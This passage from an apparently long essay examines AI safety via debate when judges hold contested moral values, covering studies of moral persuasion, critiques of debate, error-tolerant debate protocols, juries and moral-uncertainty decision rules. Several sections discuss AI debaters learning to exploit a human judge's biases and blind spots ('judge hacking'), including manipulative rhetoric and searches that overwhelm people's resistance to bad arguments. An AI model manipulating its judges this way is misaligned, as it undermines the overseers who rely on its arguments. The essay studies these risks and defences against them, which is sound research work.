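But Appiah's evidence is mainly about behaviour. The New York Review of Books reports his view that moral arguments had long condemned the three practices without changing what people did. Many people may have accepted the arguments and carried on anyway. A gentleman who refused a duel on principle risked a reputation for cowardice, and a family that stopped footbinding on its own risked leaving a daughter unmarried. The official only has to give a verdict, so the kind of argument that changed a duellist's mind without stopping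 the duel might be enough to change the verdict.

Buchanan and Powell argue that there is more than one irreducible type of moral progress. On that view, better moral beliefs could count as progress even before people act on them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on progress describes much of the recent literature as trying to find a "meaningful, albeit limited" role for reason. The history of these three practices fits such a role, since people who already know the arguments against a practice have a reason to abandon it once the social penalty for doing so falls.

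### What students did after reading an argument against eating meat

In *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* (2020), Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer measured both beliefs and behaviour in a controlled study. They divided 1,332 students in four philosophy classes at the University of California, Riverside, into two groups. One group read a ten-page article in which James Rachels argues that the pleasure of eating meat doesn't justify the suffering that producing it causes. These students then discussed the article for 50 minutes and could watch a video from an organisation opposed to meat eating. The other group did the same with material on giving to charity. Cokelet and Singer expected the first group to buy substantially less meat, while Schwitzgebel expected no detectable effect, partly because ethics professors report eating about as much meat as other professors.

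In a questionnaire about a week later, 43% of the meat group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of the charity group. The researchers also obtained 13,642 campus food receipts for 495 of the students. Among purchases of at least $4.99, about the price of a cheeseburger, the proportion containing meat fell from 52% to 45% in the meat group and stayed at 52% in the charity group. Many students seem to have cut down on meat a little, rather than a few becoming vegetarian. Rachels probably gave them what Williams calls an internal reason, because most people already think it is wrong to cause great suffering for a small pleasure.

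The assignment of students to discussion groups was only partly random, since the researchers couldn't fully control who joined which group. They also gave students $10 restaurant vouchers to see what they would buy, but students used only a third of them. About 10% of each group's voucher purchases were meatless.

The researchers also could not tell whether the argument itself had persuaded the students. Emotion may have contributed, and so may the teaching assistants, since vegetarians led all the discussions of meat. Among students assigned the same article, the proportion who called factory-farmed meat unethical ranged from 27% under one assistant to 59% under another. Value arguments can also backfire. Students who read Singer's case for giving money to charity instead of spending it on luxuries were less likely than the others to say they planned to avoid expensive luxuries.

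The same researchers tried to separate some of these influences in *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (2023). They had 730 students read Rachels and showed the video to about half of them. Most of the teaching assistants weren't vegetarian. Agreement that factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from 37% to 54%, and the video made no detectable difference to this. Among the 113 students with usable receipts, meat fell from 30% to 23% of purchases, while it stayed at about 30% among 226 students who hadn't taken the classes. It fell to 21% for students who saw the video and 25% for those who didn't. The drop without the video only just reached statistical significance, so the evidence that reading and calm discussion changed students' opinions is stronger than the evidence that they changed what students bought.

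These results suggest that a short encounter with a moral argument can change people's values, as the open-values rule requires. They don't show that the change is usually for the better. Schwitzgebel and colleagues chose meat as their topic partly because philosophers who write about it widely agree that typical North Americans should eat less factory-farmed meat. There is no such agreement about the official's w.

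### The comparison with Go

Unlike the teaching assistants, AI debaters would have trained on thousands of debates to find whatever moves their judges. Ngo (2021), in *Why I'm excited about Debate*, sees their skill as a strength of the method. He compares a question to a position in Go, a board game with an enormous number of possible games. One game between very strong players is good evidence of who wins from that position, just as the short debate about Alaska and Bali was evidence about the arguments nobody made.

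Charlie Steiner objected in the comments on Ngo's post that moral arguments differ from Go. Everyone knows the rules of Go and how to score it, so people need help only with searching through the possible games. For debate to work the same way on moral questions, people would have to know the rules of good moral argument and recognise when a debater followed them. But people's reactions sometimes conflict with the standards they endorse. An official who believes that patients' looks shouldn't matter may still be swayed by a photograph of a pretty child. A search for winning arguments will find weaknesses like this. Designers could try to correct the weaknesses first, but then the corrections rather than the debate would align the system, and debate would only be a fancy search for whatever people approve of.

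Steiner adds that no move in Go can rearrange the board so that the opponent can't win. A value argument can come close to making a win impossible. If A's debater persuades the official to lower w to 0.3, Programme B has to save more than 333 people to win, up from 200.

Eliezer Yudkowsky used simple statistics in the same comments to show how a search like this can go wrong. In his model, applied here to arguments, each argument has a true quality v, but the judge sees only its apparent quality, u = v + d, where d is the judge's error. Suppose v and d are independent and normally distributed around 0. If both have a variance of 1, arguments with an apparent quality of 3 have an average true quality of 1.5. But if the variance of d rises to 10, arguments with an apparent quality of 11 have an average true quality of only 1. A debater that searches more widely is also more likely to find kinds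 of argument on which the judge's errors are large. Yudkowsky thinks that people's resistance to bad arguments evolved to cope with human persuaders, and that a strong enough search would overcome it.

Yudkowsky was describing a single system that produces whatever people rate highly, whereas a debate has an opponent who is also searching for arguments. If A's debater shows the official the photograph, B's debater can remind the official that looks aren't supposed to matter. Steiner's weaknesses are by definition cases where people react in ways that violate their own standards, so those standards always give the official a reason to discount an argument that exploits one. This reply works if the opponent spots the trick and the official can set the photograph aside. It fails if A's debater has already persuaded the official that looks do matter.

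Another commenter, William_S, suggested making debaters split their arguments into single steps that people could judge separately, as they might check a proof. The helicopter argument is easy to split, because the official can confirm that the rescue happened, check that it implies a weight of at least 0.75, and then consider whether an emergency differs from a budget. The photograph, however, has no steps to check. A debate could exclude arguments like this, but it would lose some of the appeals to imagination that Williams considered part of deliberation.

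Ngo agreed with Yudkowsky that people's judgment fails under enough pressure. But he hopes debate will let people judge more complex arguments than they otherwise could, for long enough to help researchers find a better method. Some evidence from questions with known answers is encouraging. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk published by FAR.AI, describes a study led by Samuel Arnesen in which judges became more accurate as the debaters became stronger. If stronger debaters had mainly found better tricks, accuracy should have fallen. But the talk reports that DeepMind found no benefit from debate on tasks such as general-knowledge tests. Neither result shows what happens when debaters try to change a judge's values.

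Restricting debaters to facts wouldn't solve the problem. When Rafael Harth suggested using debate only for subjects like physics and mathematics, Steiner replied that a debater might still win by cheating. In the funding case, A's debater could exploit the official's distrust of the neighbouring hospitals without mentioning values. A strict moderator might also stop B's debater from objecting to the photograph, because "you don't think looks should matter" is a remark about what the official ought to care about.

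## The case for protocols that work around the judge's errors

Under either rule, the official's weight decides the verdict, whether or not the debaters have changed that weight. Some researchers would rather design the debate so that no small set of judgments can decide the outcome alone. No debater would try to change the official's view about outsiders, but a verdict would count only if it held up even when that view was wrong.

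Protocols that work around the judge's errors should appeal to both sides of the dispute about value arguments. They wouldn't train AI systems to change what people care about, and a judge's blind spot wouldn't pass directly into the training data. The designers wouldn't need to know where the blind spot was.

### An allowance for errors in unknown places

In 2025, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, proposed a protocol of this kind. They think of debate as a shortcut through a very large computation that would settle a hard question by asking a person many small ones. They call the person an oracle and use H to stand for them, as in the original theory of debate. They write H: X → ΔY, where X is the set of questions and Y is the set of answers. The Δ means that H gives each answer a probability, because a person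 may answer the same question differently on different days.

Asking the judge the same question again averages out random variation in the answers but not systematic error. The computation could avoid systematic error only by reaching its result through different questions, which the researchers think is a lot to require. They start instead from a debate that would be safe if the judge made no errors, or only random ones, and add a rule that keeps it safe when the judge also makes a limited number of systematic errors.

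H is assumed to be wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from a distribution μ, which specifies how often each question comes up. Nobody knows which questions H gets wrong. If there are 1,000 equally common questions and ε is 1%, H gets at most ten wrong.

One debater, Alice, tries to convince the judge that a claim is true, and the other, Bob, tries to show that it isn't. Bob also chooses a rule R that marks some of the questions. Whenever the person answers a marked question during the debate, Bob may replace that answer with any other. The marked questions can make up no more than ε of μ, so in the example he can mark up to ten.

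If both debaters had unlimited computing power, Alice could win exactly when some argument for her claim survives any overwriting that Bob's allowance permits. This protects against real errors. If the person is wrong on eight questions, for example, Bob could mark them and write in the correct answers. An argument that survives everything Bob could do also survives this, so Alice's claim would have won before a judge who made no mistakes.

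Arguments that depend on every step lose under this rule. If Alice's case needs twenty answers all to be right, Bob can overturn it by changing one. She does better with a case that still holds when some answers are changed. Suppose her claim holds if most of a particular hundred questions come out in her favour. If 55 do, Bob can flip ten, leaving her with 45, and she loses. If 70 do, she keeps 60 and wins.

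*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* contains a similar rule, under which Bob wins if he shows that Alice's conclusion is too sensitive to small errors in her supporting claims. Its example is a claim that is true if most published papers support it. If Alice says that two-thirds of the papers do and the claim is false, she must have misdescribed at least a sixth of all the papers, which is a quarter of those she counts on her side. Bob can therefore check one of those at random and have at least a one in four chance of exposing her. If she relies on 50 papers out of 99, a single misdescribed paper could overturn the result, and Bob might have to check all 50. But this protocol treats the judge's answer as correct once the debate reaches a question simple enough to ask directly, so Bob can use it to expose Alice's mistakes but not the judge's.

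Bob can't list every question he marks in the UK AISI protocol, because the list would be impossibly long. The researchers suggest saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, after he has seen the original question. Before each consultation with the person, Cliff decides whether to mark the question and is then reset to his saved state, so that he can't change his policy partway through. Testing Cliff on questions drawn from μ shows whether he marks too many. But Cliff would have to work out his whole strategy in advance, which could be very hard. And if Bob's computing power is limited, he can mark only sets of questions that he can describe efficiently, so a judge whose errors follow a complicated pattern might still mislead the debate.

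### Which questions to count and how many are wrong

The guarantee depends on μ, and there are at least two candidates for μ. The natural distribution consists of the questions people ordinarily face, and the induced distribution consists of the questions trained debaters end up putting to the judge. These could be very different. A judge who is wrong on one ordinary question in 200 might be wrong on most of the strange questions a debater has learned to ask, because those could make up less than 1% of the questions people ordinarily face.

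Designers can observe the induced distribution by running the debaters, whereas they may not know the natural one. But to measure ε, they also need an answer key to tell how many of the questions that come up the person gets wrong.

Discussion of the proposal produced two partial answers. Designers could give a sample of questions to teams with more expertise and time, and count how often the teams disagree with the original judge. Or they could raise ε until the debate stopped settling anything useful, then lower it a little. The second method gives as much protection as is possible while keeping the debate useful, which could be much less than the designers need.

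### Overwriting a moral weight

The UK AISI proposal has no moral examples. Applying it to the official's weight is an original extension, and the institute's researchers haven't endorsed the conclusions.

An isolated blind spot is the favourable case. Suppose the official answers 1,000 equally common questions about health services and gets only five wrong, all about prisoners, whose pain the official dismisses. With ε at 1%, Bob can overwrite up to ten answers. If Alice defends a hospital plan on the ground that making prisoners wait does no moral harm, Bob overwrites those five and her argument fails. She then needs an argument that works whether or not prisoners' pain matters, perhaps that the plan treats everybody sooner. The verdict no longer depends on the blind spot, although the official still has it and may never hear about it.

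An error in the weight given to outsiders is harder to contain. If 20% of the questions depend on that weight, the error could make up to 200 answers wrong, but Bob can overwrite only ten, so the guarantee no longer applies. Raising ε to 20% would let Bob overwrite all 200, but it would also let him overwrite any other 200. He could then flip the answers to all 100 questions in Alice's earlier argument, including the 70 that supported her.

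The count also depends on how designers divide up the debate, even though the official's mistake stays the same. If they asked the official for w once and reused the answer everywhere, the mistake would affect one question in 1,000, which Bob could easily overwrite. If they asked again for every clinic and ambulance route, it would affect 200.

Bob can also replace a correct weight with a wrong one. If Alice defends Programme A, he replaces the official's 0.5 with 1, and B comes out ahead. If she defends Programme B before an official who already has w = 1, he replaces it with 0.5, even if 1 is the right weight, and A comes out ahead. Neither programme can win, so the protocol withholds a verdict without correcting any mistaken weight.

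Some verdicts would still hold. If Programme A saved 160 people instead of 100, it would win at every weight from 0 to 1, because B is worth at most 150 in that range. But the proposal lets Bob write in any answer, including a weight of 2. Designers could limit him to answers that a reasonable person might give, but they would then have to decide which answers those are.

Withholding a verdict is fairly safe in training, where designers can drop the question, although the model then gets no guidance on the questions where values matter most. It is less safe for advice, because the official still has a budget to spend and, without a verdict, will probably fund Programme A based on their own weight of 0.5.

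### When a moral answer is an error

Saying that H is wrong on some fraction of moral questions requires a standard for what makes a moral answer wrong. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda on the weaknesses of human supervision, lists "moral blind spots" as a source of systematic error alongside limited attention and flawed reasoning. But it assumes that the AI system's output has a true quality that people could know in theory. Someone who thinks there is no such truth about w, and no other standard by which 0.5 is mistaken, would set its contribution to ε at zero, and the official's weight would stand, as it does under a fixed-values rule.

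Researchers at the same institute also describe values in a way that makes errors harder to identify. In a workshop proposal, *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues describe people's values as hidden and dependent on context, differing between cultures and changing over time. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, they argue that making AI systems behave as people want is largely a problem about people, because human judgments enter at every stage, from curating training data to auditing the finished system. They list five bottlenecks in human supervision: limited attention, limited reasoning about what would have happened otherwise, limited expertise, biased judgement, and plural and contested values. The official's 0.5 could belong under either of the last two. If it is a bias, it should count towards ε, but if it is one side of a legitimate disagreement,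 Bob removes a view that somebody was entitled to hold when he overwrites it.

Errors can be partly measured against the most modest standard, the judge's own commitments. If the official's 1,000 answers include thirty separate pairs that contradict each other, at least thirty answers must be wrong, so ε is at least 3%. Nobody has to know which answer in each pair is wrong, which suits the protocol. But an official who undervalues outsiders in every answer never contradicts themselves, so counting contradictions can show that an allowance for error is too small but not that it is large enough.

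Giving the official a month to reconsider a sample of answers would come closer to the standard of reflective equilibrium. It would show how many answers change with reflection. But some of those changes might be for the worse, and some mistakes might remain.

### Selecting and training judges

Designers can also try to reduce the judge's errors before the debate begins. Irving and Askell suspect that debate works only for judges above some threshold of ability. If they are right, a modest improvement in the judges could matter a great deal.

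UK AISI suggests studying whether training works better when it gives more weight to answers that judges feel confident about, and less to judges whose confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy. It also asks whether giving judges more time to reflect is worthwhile, since slower judges produce fewer labels. Designers can check confidence against known answers for factual questions, but they have no such check for an official who may be 95% sure that outsiders' interests count half as much as insiders'.

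Training judges to recognise bad arguments looks more promising. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people each judged a debate about who was guilty in a detective story. Giving one side manipulative rhetoric, such as jargon or logical fallacies, shifted judgments towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether or not it was right. People who correctly identified the side using the rhetoric chose that side 48% of the time, against 63% for everyone else. But only 30% of people identified it, and they may already have been more careful readers, so it isn't clear that teaching others to spot rhetoric would help as much.

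Liu and colleagues suggest borrowing checklists and explicit criteria from courts and competitive debating, where they make decisions more consistent. A judge might have to rate the evidence, the logic and the replies to objections before choosing a winner. When designers know about a bias, they can sometimes cancel it directly. People in the experiment were right 63% of the time when the side with the true answer spoke first and 41% when it spoke second, so designers could show each order to half the judges.

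These remedies would help with the photograph of the pretty child, and with the official who discounts a hospital's figures without asking for evidence. They do little about a weight that the official has considered calmly and still endorses. A checklist could include "count every life equally", but whoever wrote the checklist would have chosen the weight. Selecting only judges who already hold that view would have the same effect, and would be harder to notice because the judges would seem to be deciding freely.

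### Juries and shared mistakes

A jury seems to avoid this problem because it doesn't rely on any one person's values. The classic argument for juries is Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about majority voting. If each juror is right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote of three jurors is right about 65% of the time, a vote of 11 about 75%, and a vote of 101 about 98%. But if each juror is right only 40% of the time, the theorem implies that a majority vote of 101 is right about 2% of the time.

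Voudouris, Witte and Akata make the case for using juries in AI debate in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026). In judge hacking, debaters learn to win by exploiting a judge's flaws. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), Voudouris and colleagues show that a judge's systematic errors could let a dishonest debater win, and argue on theoretical grounds that a diverse jury could reduce the danger. A trick that works on one juror may fail on others with different backgrounds and assumptions, so the debater would need a trick that works on most of them.

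Suppose the right weight is 0.8. Five jurors with weights of 0.5, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1 would choose Programme B by four votes to one, because the four above the threshold of 2/3 would outvote the mistaken juror at 0.5. If all five came from the official's region and had grown up with the same rivalry, their weights might each be 0.3 lower. With weights of 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, they would choose Programme A by four to one. Adding more jurors from the same region would make that result more certain.

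Statisticians measure this dependence with a correlation, ρ, which is 0 when jurors' errors are independent and 1 when they all go wrong together. By a standard formula, n votes carry about as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones, so seven jurors with ρ = 0.95 provide little more information than one. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports correlations above 0.94 among AI jurors that all ran on the same model.

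People share biases too. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that, in AI safety research, misjudging how far sources of evidence share the same biases can make the overall assessment badly wrong even when no individual piece of evidence is. Similarly, an official who heard that seven jurors had agreed on Programme A might count their agreement as seven reasons to trust the verdict, when it was closer to one reason.

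Debaters can adapt to the obvious remedy, which is to mix the jurors. Voudouris, Witte and Akata argue that a jury has to be reliable on the worst claims a debater could steer it towards, not just on average. Jurors from two regions may disagree about each other and still share a blind spot about prisoners. A debater that discovers this can build its case around prisoners, just as a debater in the UK AISI protocol could lead a single judge towards unusual questions.

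Letting jurors talk to one another might expose some of these blind spots. Jurors from the next region could argue for a higher weight, which a fixed-values rule forbids B's debater from doing, and they would have no training in winning debates. But they would have an interest in the result if their region stood to gain, and jurors in the minority may give in to the majority without being persuaded. Voudouris, Witte and Akata leave open four questions about jury design: whether discussion helps, how to use jurors' confidence, how diverse juries should be, and whether to mix people with AI models.

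On questions of value, whoever picks a diverse jury can also determine its verdict. In the funding case, a jury chooses B only if more than half its members have a weight above 2/3. A jury of four people at 0.5 and three at 1 chooses A by one vote. Replacing one of the four with another person at 1 reverses the verdict, even though nobody has changed their views about outsiders and no new facts have come to light. Drawing jurors at random from both regions would be fairer, but it would make the majority's view the standard for whether a weight is mistaken. An official who receives the verdict "Programme A" also can't tell from it whether the vote was seven to nothing or four to three.

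## The case for verdicts that reflect moral uncertainty

A close jury vote may mean that nobody in the debate knows the right value of w. In that case, the official could treat w as an unknown, the way an engineer planning flood walls treats next year's rainfall. The official would then state in the verdict how much depends on w and how sure they are of its value.

In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord consider this kind of doubt normal, since ethics is hard and people disagree about it. One of their examples is a person who knows all the relevant facts but doesn't know how to weigh distant strangers against compatriots. They measure the doubt with credences, which are degrees of belief between 0 and 1. Suppose the official has credence p that the right weight is w = 1 and credence 1 − p that it is w = 0.5. As before, Programme A saves 100 people at home, Programme B saves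 150 in the next region, and B is better if w is above 2/3. The official therefore knows that B is better if w = 1 and A is better if w = 0.5, but doesn't know which weight is right.

### Acting on the likeliest view

The simplest rule is to act on whichever view is most likely to be right. The official funds A if p is below 1/2 and B if it is above. This rule doesn't require anyone to compare how much is at stake according to different views.

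Acting on the likeliest view does require people to count views, which causes trouble. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, imagine someone who is 90% sure that some form of utilitarianism is right but divides that credence equally among ten forms of it. The other 10% goes to egoism, the view that people should pursue their own interests. Egoism is the likeliest single theory, so this person has to follow it even when they are 90% sure that doing so is wrong. The official could run into the same problem with a credence of 0.6 in w = 1. If 0.3 rests on the idea that deaths are equally bad everywhere, and 0.3 on the idea that officials owe neighbours the same duties as residents, the likeliest single view is w = 0.5, at 0.4.

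The official can avoid this by asking which programme, rather than which theory, is most likely to be right. B then wins whenever p is above 1/2, no matter how the official divides up the reasons for it.

Neither version of the rule accounts for how bad a mistake would be. MacAskill and colleagues describe Susan, who has one dose of medicine for two patients, a human and a chimpanzee, and is evenly divided over whether the chimpanzee's welfare matters. Giving the whole dose to either patient is right on one view and extremely wrong on the other, while splitting it is slightly wrong on both. Nobody following the likeliest-view rule would split the dose, because splitting has no chance of being the right act, but it seems to be what a conscientious person would choose.

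### Weighing what is at stake

By default, MacAskill and colleagues favour maximising expected choiceworthiness. An option's choiceworthiness is the strength of the reasons for choosing it on a given moral view. To find the expected choiceworthiness, the official multiplies the option's choiceworthiness on each view by their credence in that view and adds up the results, as a gambler averages over the possible outcomes of a bet. *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty* (*Ergo*, 2025) describes a similar case, in which a lottery winner can't decide between an effective charity and close family.

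Programme A scores 100 on both views. Programme B scores 150 if w = 1 and 75 if w = 0.5, so if p is the probability that w = 1, its expected score is 150p + 75(1 − p), or 75 + 75p. This is more than 100 when p is above 1/3. The threshold is below one half because wrongly choosing A loses 50, while wrongly choosing B loses only 25. An official who is 60% sure that w = 0.5 should therefore fund B, which has an expected score of 105 compared with 100 for A.

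This rule also allows for compromises like Susan's. Suppose Programme C would save 60 people at home and 70 in the next region. It scores 95 if w = 0.5, which is less than A, and 130 if w = 1, which is less than B. But its expected score is 95 + 35p, which is higher than A's and B's when p is between 1/7 and 1/2. At p = 0.4, C scores highest, with 109.

### Comparing stakes across moral views

The threshold of 1/3 assumes that a life in the official's own region has the same value on both views. MacAskill and colleagues use the case of Sophie to show why this is open to question. Sophie believes that the welfare of her family and friends matters more than that of strangers, but then decides that everyone's welfare matters equally. She might have concluded that her relationships add no moral value, which would lower the value of her family's welfare to that of strangers. Or she might have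 concluded that she stands in a morally valuable relationship to everybody, which would raise the value of strangers' welfare to that of her family's.

The official faces the same choice of unit. If moving from w = 0.5 to w = 1 means that outsiders' deaths are worse than the official had thought, then 50 is at stake on the second view and 25 on the first, and the threshold is 1/3. If it means that local ties add less than the official had thought, then an outsider's life counts as 1 on both views. A is then worth 200 and B 150 on the first view, while A is worth 100 and B 150 on the second, so 50 is at stake on each view and the threshold is 1/2.

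MacAskill and colleagues treat these as two different theories that happen to rank options alike, and they would have the official divide p between them. An equal division puts the threshold at 0.4. They also think the division should depend on what persuaded the person. Someone who accepts equality because it is simpler should lean towards the version in which local ties add nothing, while someone who accepts it because it is arbitrary whom they are related to should lean towards the other. In a debate, this gives B's debater a reason to prefer the argument from arbitrariness even if both are equally convincing, because B can win with less credence in the version it supports.

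The official could instead give both views equal influence by scaling their scores until the gap between A and B is the same size on each. Weighing the stakes then makes no difference, and the threshold returns to 1/2. MacAskill and colleagues recommend scaling each view's scores to have equal variance, but only for views that people have no other way to compare. They argue that scaling gives strange results when another comparison is possible. For example, someone who had counted only humans might begin to count each animal at half the value of a human. In a world of 100 humans and 800 animals, scaling the old and new views to the same range would cut the value of each human to a fifth of what it was, although the person hadn't changed their mind about humans.

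In the funding case, the official knows that both views count lives and differ only on how much some of them matter, and scaling would discard that information. But the official would still have to decide which lives' value to hold fixed across the two views, and more facts about the two programmes wouldn't settle that.

### Bargaining in a moral parliament

In 2009 Bostrom suggested a third rule, as a metaphor that he didn't think was exactly correct. The official imagines a parliament in which each moral view has delegates in proportion to the official's credence in it. The delegates bargain and vote, and the official does what they decide. In Newberry and Ord's version, the delegates believe that a lottery will pick the option, with each option's chance of winning equal to its share of the votes. This gives even a large majority a reason to offer concessions, since a small minority might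 win. The official then skips the lottery and takes the option with the most votes.

Their main example shows how far the three rules can diverge. Kira is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She has 40% credence that only human welfare matters, which favours the pie because she would enjoy it most. She has 30% credence in a view on which pigs matter too but clams don't, 10% in a view on which both matter, and 20% in an absolute ban on pork. The most likely theory favours the pie, but the linguine is the option most likely to be permissible, at 50%. Expected choiceworthiness probably favours the curry, because a great deal may be at stake for the animals, while little is at stake on the human-welfare view beyond Kira's enjoyment of one meal. The parliament probably favours the curry too, because no delegates strongly object to it.

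With only Programmes A and B available, the official's delegates have nothing to trade, and B wins when p is above 1/2. If Programme C is added, then at p = 0.55 they can all vote for it, because each prefers it to a lottery between A and B. Delegates who accept w = 0.5 value C at 95 and the lottery at about 86, while those who accept w = 1 value C at 130 and the lottery at 127.5. Maximising expected choiceworthiness at the same credence would instead select B, which scores about 116 to C's 114.

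| Rule, with only A and B available | B wins when p is above |
|---|---|
| Act on the likeliest view | 1/2 |
| Maximise expected choiceworthiness, holding the value of a local life fixed | 1/3 |
| Maximise expected choiceworthiness, holding the value of an outsider's life fixed | 1/2 |
| Maximise expected choiceworthiness after scaling the stakes to be equal | 1/2 |
| Moral parliament | 1/2 |

The parliament can give inconsistent results over several decisions. Suppose three views have equal credence and rank three programmes ABC, BCA and CAB. Two-thirds of the delegates then prefer A to B, two-thirds B to C, and two-thirds C to A. An official making these choices one at a time could switch from C to B, from B to A, and then back to C. Newberry and Ord call this a major theoretical defect. It would disappear if the parliament settled every decision of the official's life at once, but nobody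 could do that calculation.

### Debating credences and reporting conditions

These philosophers' rules suggest a debate protocol, though none of them designed one. Before the debate, the official states credences over several weights instead of choosing a single weight, perhaps 30% for w = 1 and 70% for w = 0.5. The debaters first argue about the facts, which determine the threshold of 2/3, and then about the credences. B's debater tries to show that 30% is too low, and A's debater defends it or argues that it is too high.

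The result is a conditional verdict, such as "B if outsiders count at least two thirds as much as residents, and otherwise A". The official's credences before and after the debate appear below it, along with the rule for acting on them. A colleague who puts w at 0.8 can see that B is better, which they couldn't learn from a verdict under a fixed-values rule. A model trained on conditional verdicts could also learn how the answer depends on w without adopting anyone's value for it.

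Language models probably won't produce verdicts that reflect moral uncertainty without special training. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) compared models with people on dilemmas about which patient should receive a kidney. Where people continued to disagree, the models tended to settle on a single recommendation. Training them on a small number of human decisions made them express indecision more often, but they still didn't match people on when to be undecided. A model judge might therefore report 30% for every contested value, which would seem modest but give the official no useful information.

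The table suggests which cases to refer for further deliberation. Under every rule, the official should fund A if p is below 1/3 and B if p is above 1/2. The answer depends on how the official compares stakes only when p is between those figures, so a debate that ends with p = 0.4 should go to more people, or to the same people with more time.

Conditional verdicts become harder to use as more values are disputed. Suppose 100 of the 150 people B would save are children, all of A's patients are adults, and the official is also unsure how much more a child's life should count. If a child's life counts c times as much as an adult's, B is better when w is above 100/(100c + 50), which is 2/3 if c = 1 but only 1/2 if c = 1.5. An official could still read a chart of two weights, but a decision involving ten weights would need a summary, and whoever wrote it would choose which values to mention.

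### Evolution as a reason for doubt

An official who feels certain of 0.5 might not see why they should state credences. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, discuss arguments that people should be less sure of their moral beliefs because natural selection shaped those beliefs without regard to their truth. They compare this to learning that you believe baobab trees are native to Australia only because someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The trees might be native to Australia anyway, but you no longer have a good reason to think so.

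If favouring one's own group helped early humans survive, the official's 0.5 may have a similar origin. As with the baobabs, this is a reason for doubt rather than for switching to w = 1, so an official who began at p = 0.05 might reasonably move towards the middle. Dale and Saad acknowledge that these arguments are extremely controversial, but an argument that might be sound can still justify some loss of confidence. They also warn that an AI system that learns to reject beliefs with tribal origins might go too far and also reject well-founded beliefs about the importance of friends and family.

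This danger leads Dale and Saad to propose a parliament of actual AI systems. Capable systems will come across arguments for revising their values, and nobody knows which ones they should accept. A system that changes its values too little can usually be corrected later, but a powerful system that changes them wrongly might cause a catastrophe. Dale and Saad would therefore give power to a group of AI systems with different outlooks and let the group act only when most or all of its members agree. A bad argument that convinces one member may not convince the others, in which case the group does nothing.

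One proposed test would use three copies of GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, with one trained to reason as a utilitarian, one as a believer in strict moral rules, and one as a defender of common-sense morality. Experimenters would show them invented evidence that the belief that early death is bad evolved for reasons unrelated to moral truth. The three would then vote on whether to kill a person in exchange for a slightly larger budget, and one vote against killing would be enough to pass the test.

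This parliament works much less well for the health budget. Members who accept w = 0.5 and members who accept w = 1 would never agree, so neither programme would get the money and at least 100 people would die. Dale and Saad accept that their approach is much less appealing where inaction is also risky, as in combat or motorway driving. They also have doubts about letting members debate, since this could lead to groupthink or give one member too much influence. One of their alternatives has two chambers, one whose members debate and another whose members decide independently.

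### The price of waiting

Irving and Askell think inaction is usually a safe fallback, but they note a similar exception in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*. A driver whose brakes have failed must swerve one way or the other, however uncertain the driver is. They defend waiting partly because it leaves people where they would have been without a powerful AI system. That is a good reason to avoid an irreversible experiment, but a weak one for withholding both programmes from patients whom either could have saved.

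MacAskill and colleagues work out how long waiting is worthwhile by asking how much better the decision would be if the decision-maker knew the moral truth. They imagine a foundation deciding whether to spend $10 million on preventing malaria or on freeing hens from cages. The malaria grant would provide 100,000 years of healthy life. The foundation's leader has only 1% credence that the hens' conditions matter, but if they do, the hen grant would be worth 3.8 million such years. Learning the truth therefore has a 1% chance of improving the decision by 3.7 million years, which makes it worth 37,000 years on average. Providing that many years through malaria prevention would cost $3.7 million, so the leader should be willing to spend up to that much to find out.

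Measured in local lives, knowing the right w is worth 50p to the official when p is below 1/3, and 25(1 − p) when it is above. The value peaks at about 17 lives, when p = 1/3. If each month of delay led to five more deaths in the official's region, it would be worth deliberating for at most three months at that credence, even if deliberation were certain to find the answer. At p = 0.1, the limit would be one month. Real deliberation leaves people uncertain, so the real limits are shorter. It therefore makes sense to refer only the close cases, provided the referral has a deadline and someone is prepared to decide when it arrives.

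### Who sets the credences

MacAskill and colleagues leave open whether their rules apply to the credences a person has or to those the evidence supports. The difference matters when the judge may be mistaken, because a prejudiced official might put p at 0.01, and all the rules would then favour A. Using the credences the evidence supports would exclude the official's figure, but someone would have to say what the evidence supports. When MacAskill and colleagues apply their approach to abortion and eating meat, they conclude that moral uncertainty settles neither question without controversial assumptions about credences and about how to compare stakes.

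A developer might instead take p from a survey. Szabo and Modgil (2026), in *Accounting for Context*, set the credence in a moral theory to the proportion of people who endorse it. If 40% of people in the two regions thought every life should count equally, p would be 0.4. This is a reasonable way to share influence among people who disagree, but it has the same weakness as calling a value mistaken because most people reject it, since a popular view can still be wrong.

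Szabo and Modgil also argue that credences should change with the situation. In their example, a small firefighting robot in a burning hospital can save either an unconscious patient or a store of insulin that many people will need if a military blockade continues. Because the robot has little time to predict whether the blockade will continue, they would reduce the credence in judging by consequences, but only when assessing the insulin.

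If the credence given to a moral view differs between options, an option can win even though every view ranks it lower. Suppose one view scores B above A by 11 to 10, and another scores B above A by 2 to 1. If the first view gets 90% of the credence for A but only 10% for B, A scores 9.1 and B scores 2.9, so A wins. Szabo and Modgil compare this to a statistical paradox in which a pattern found in every group reverses when the groups are combined, and they don't think it is necessarily a fault. In a debate, it seems better to keep doubt about an option's score separate from doubt about which view is right. The debaters can check a doubtful score for B against the records, but this would be much harder if the doubt were included in the credence p.

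### Small credences in extreme views

Maximising expected choiceworthiness can let a view that the official barely believes decide the verdict. Suppose the official has 99% credence in w = 0.5 and 1% credence that the region's past wrongs make each death next door count for 100 local ones. The average weight is then about 1.5, and B wins by 224 to 100. At 1% credence, any weight above about 17 would change the verdict.

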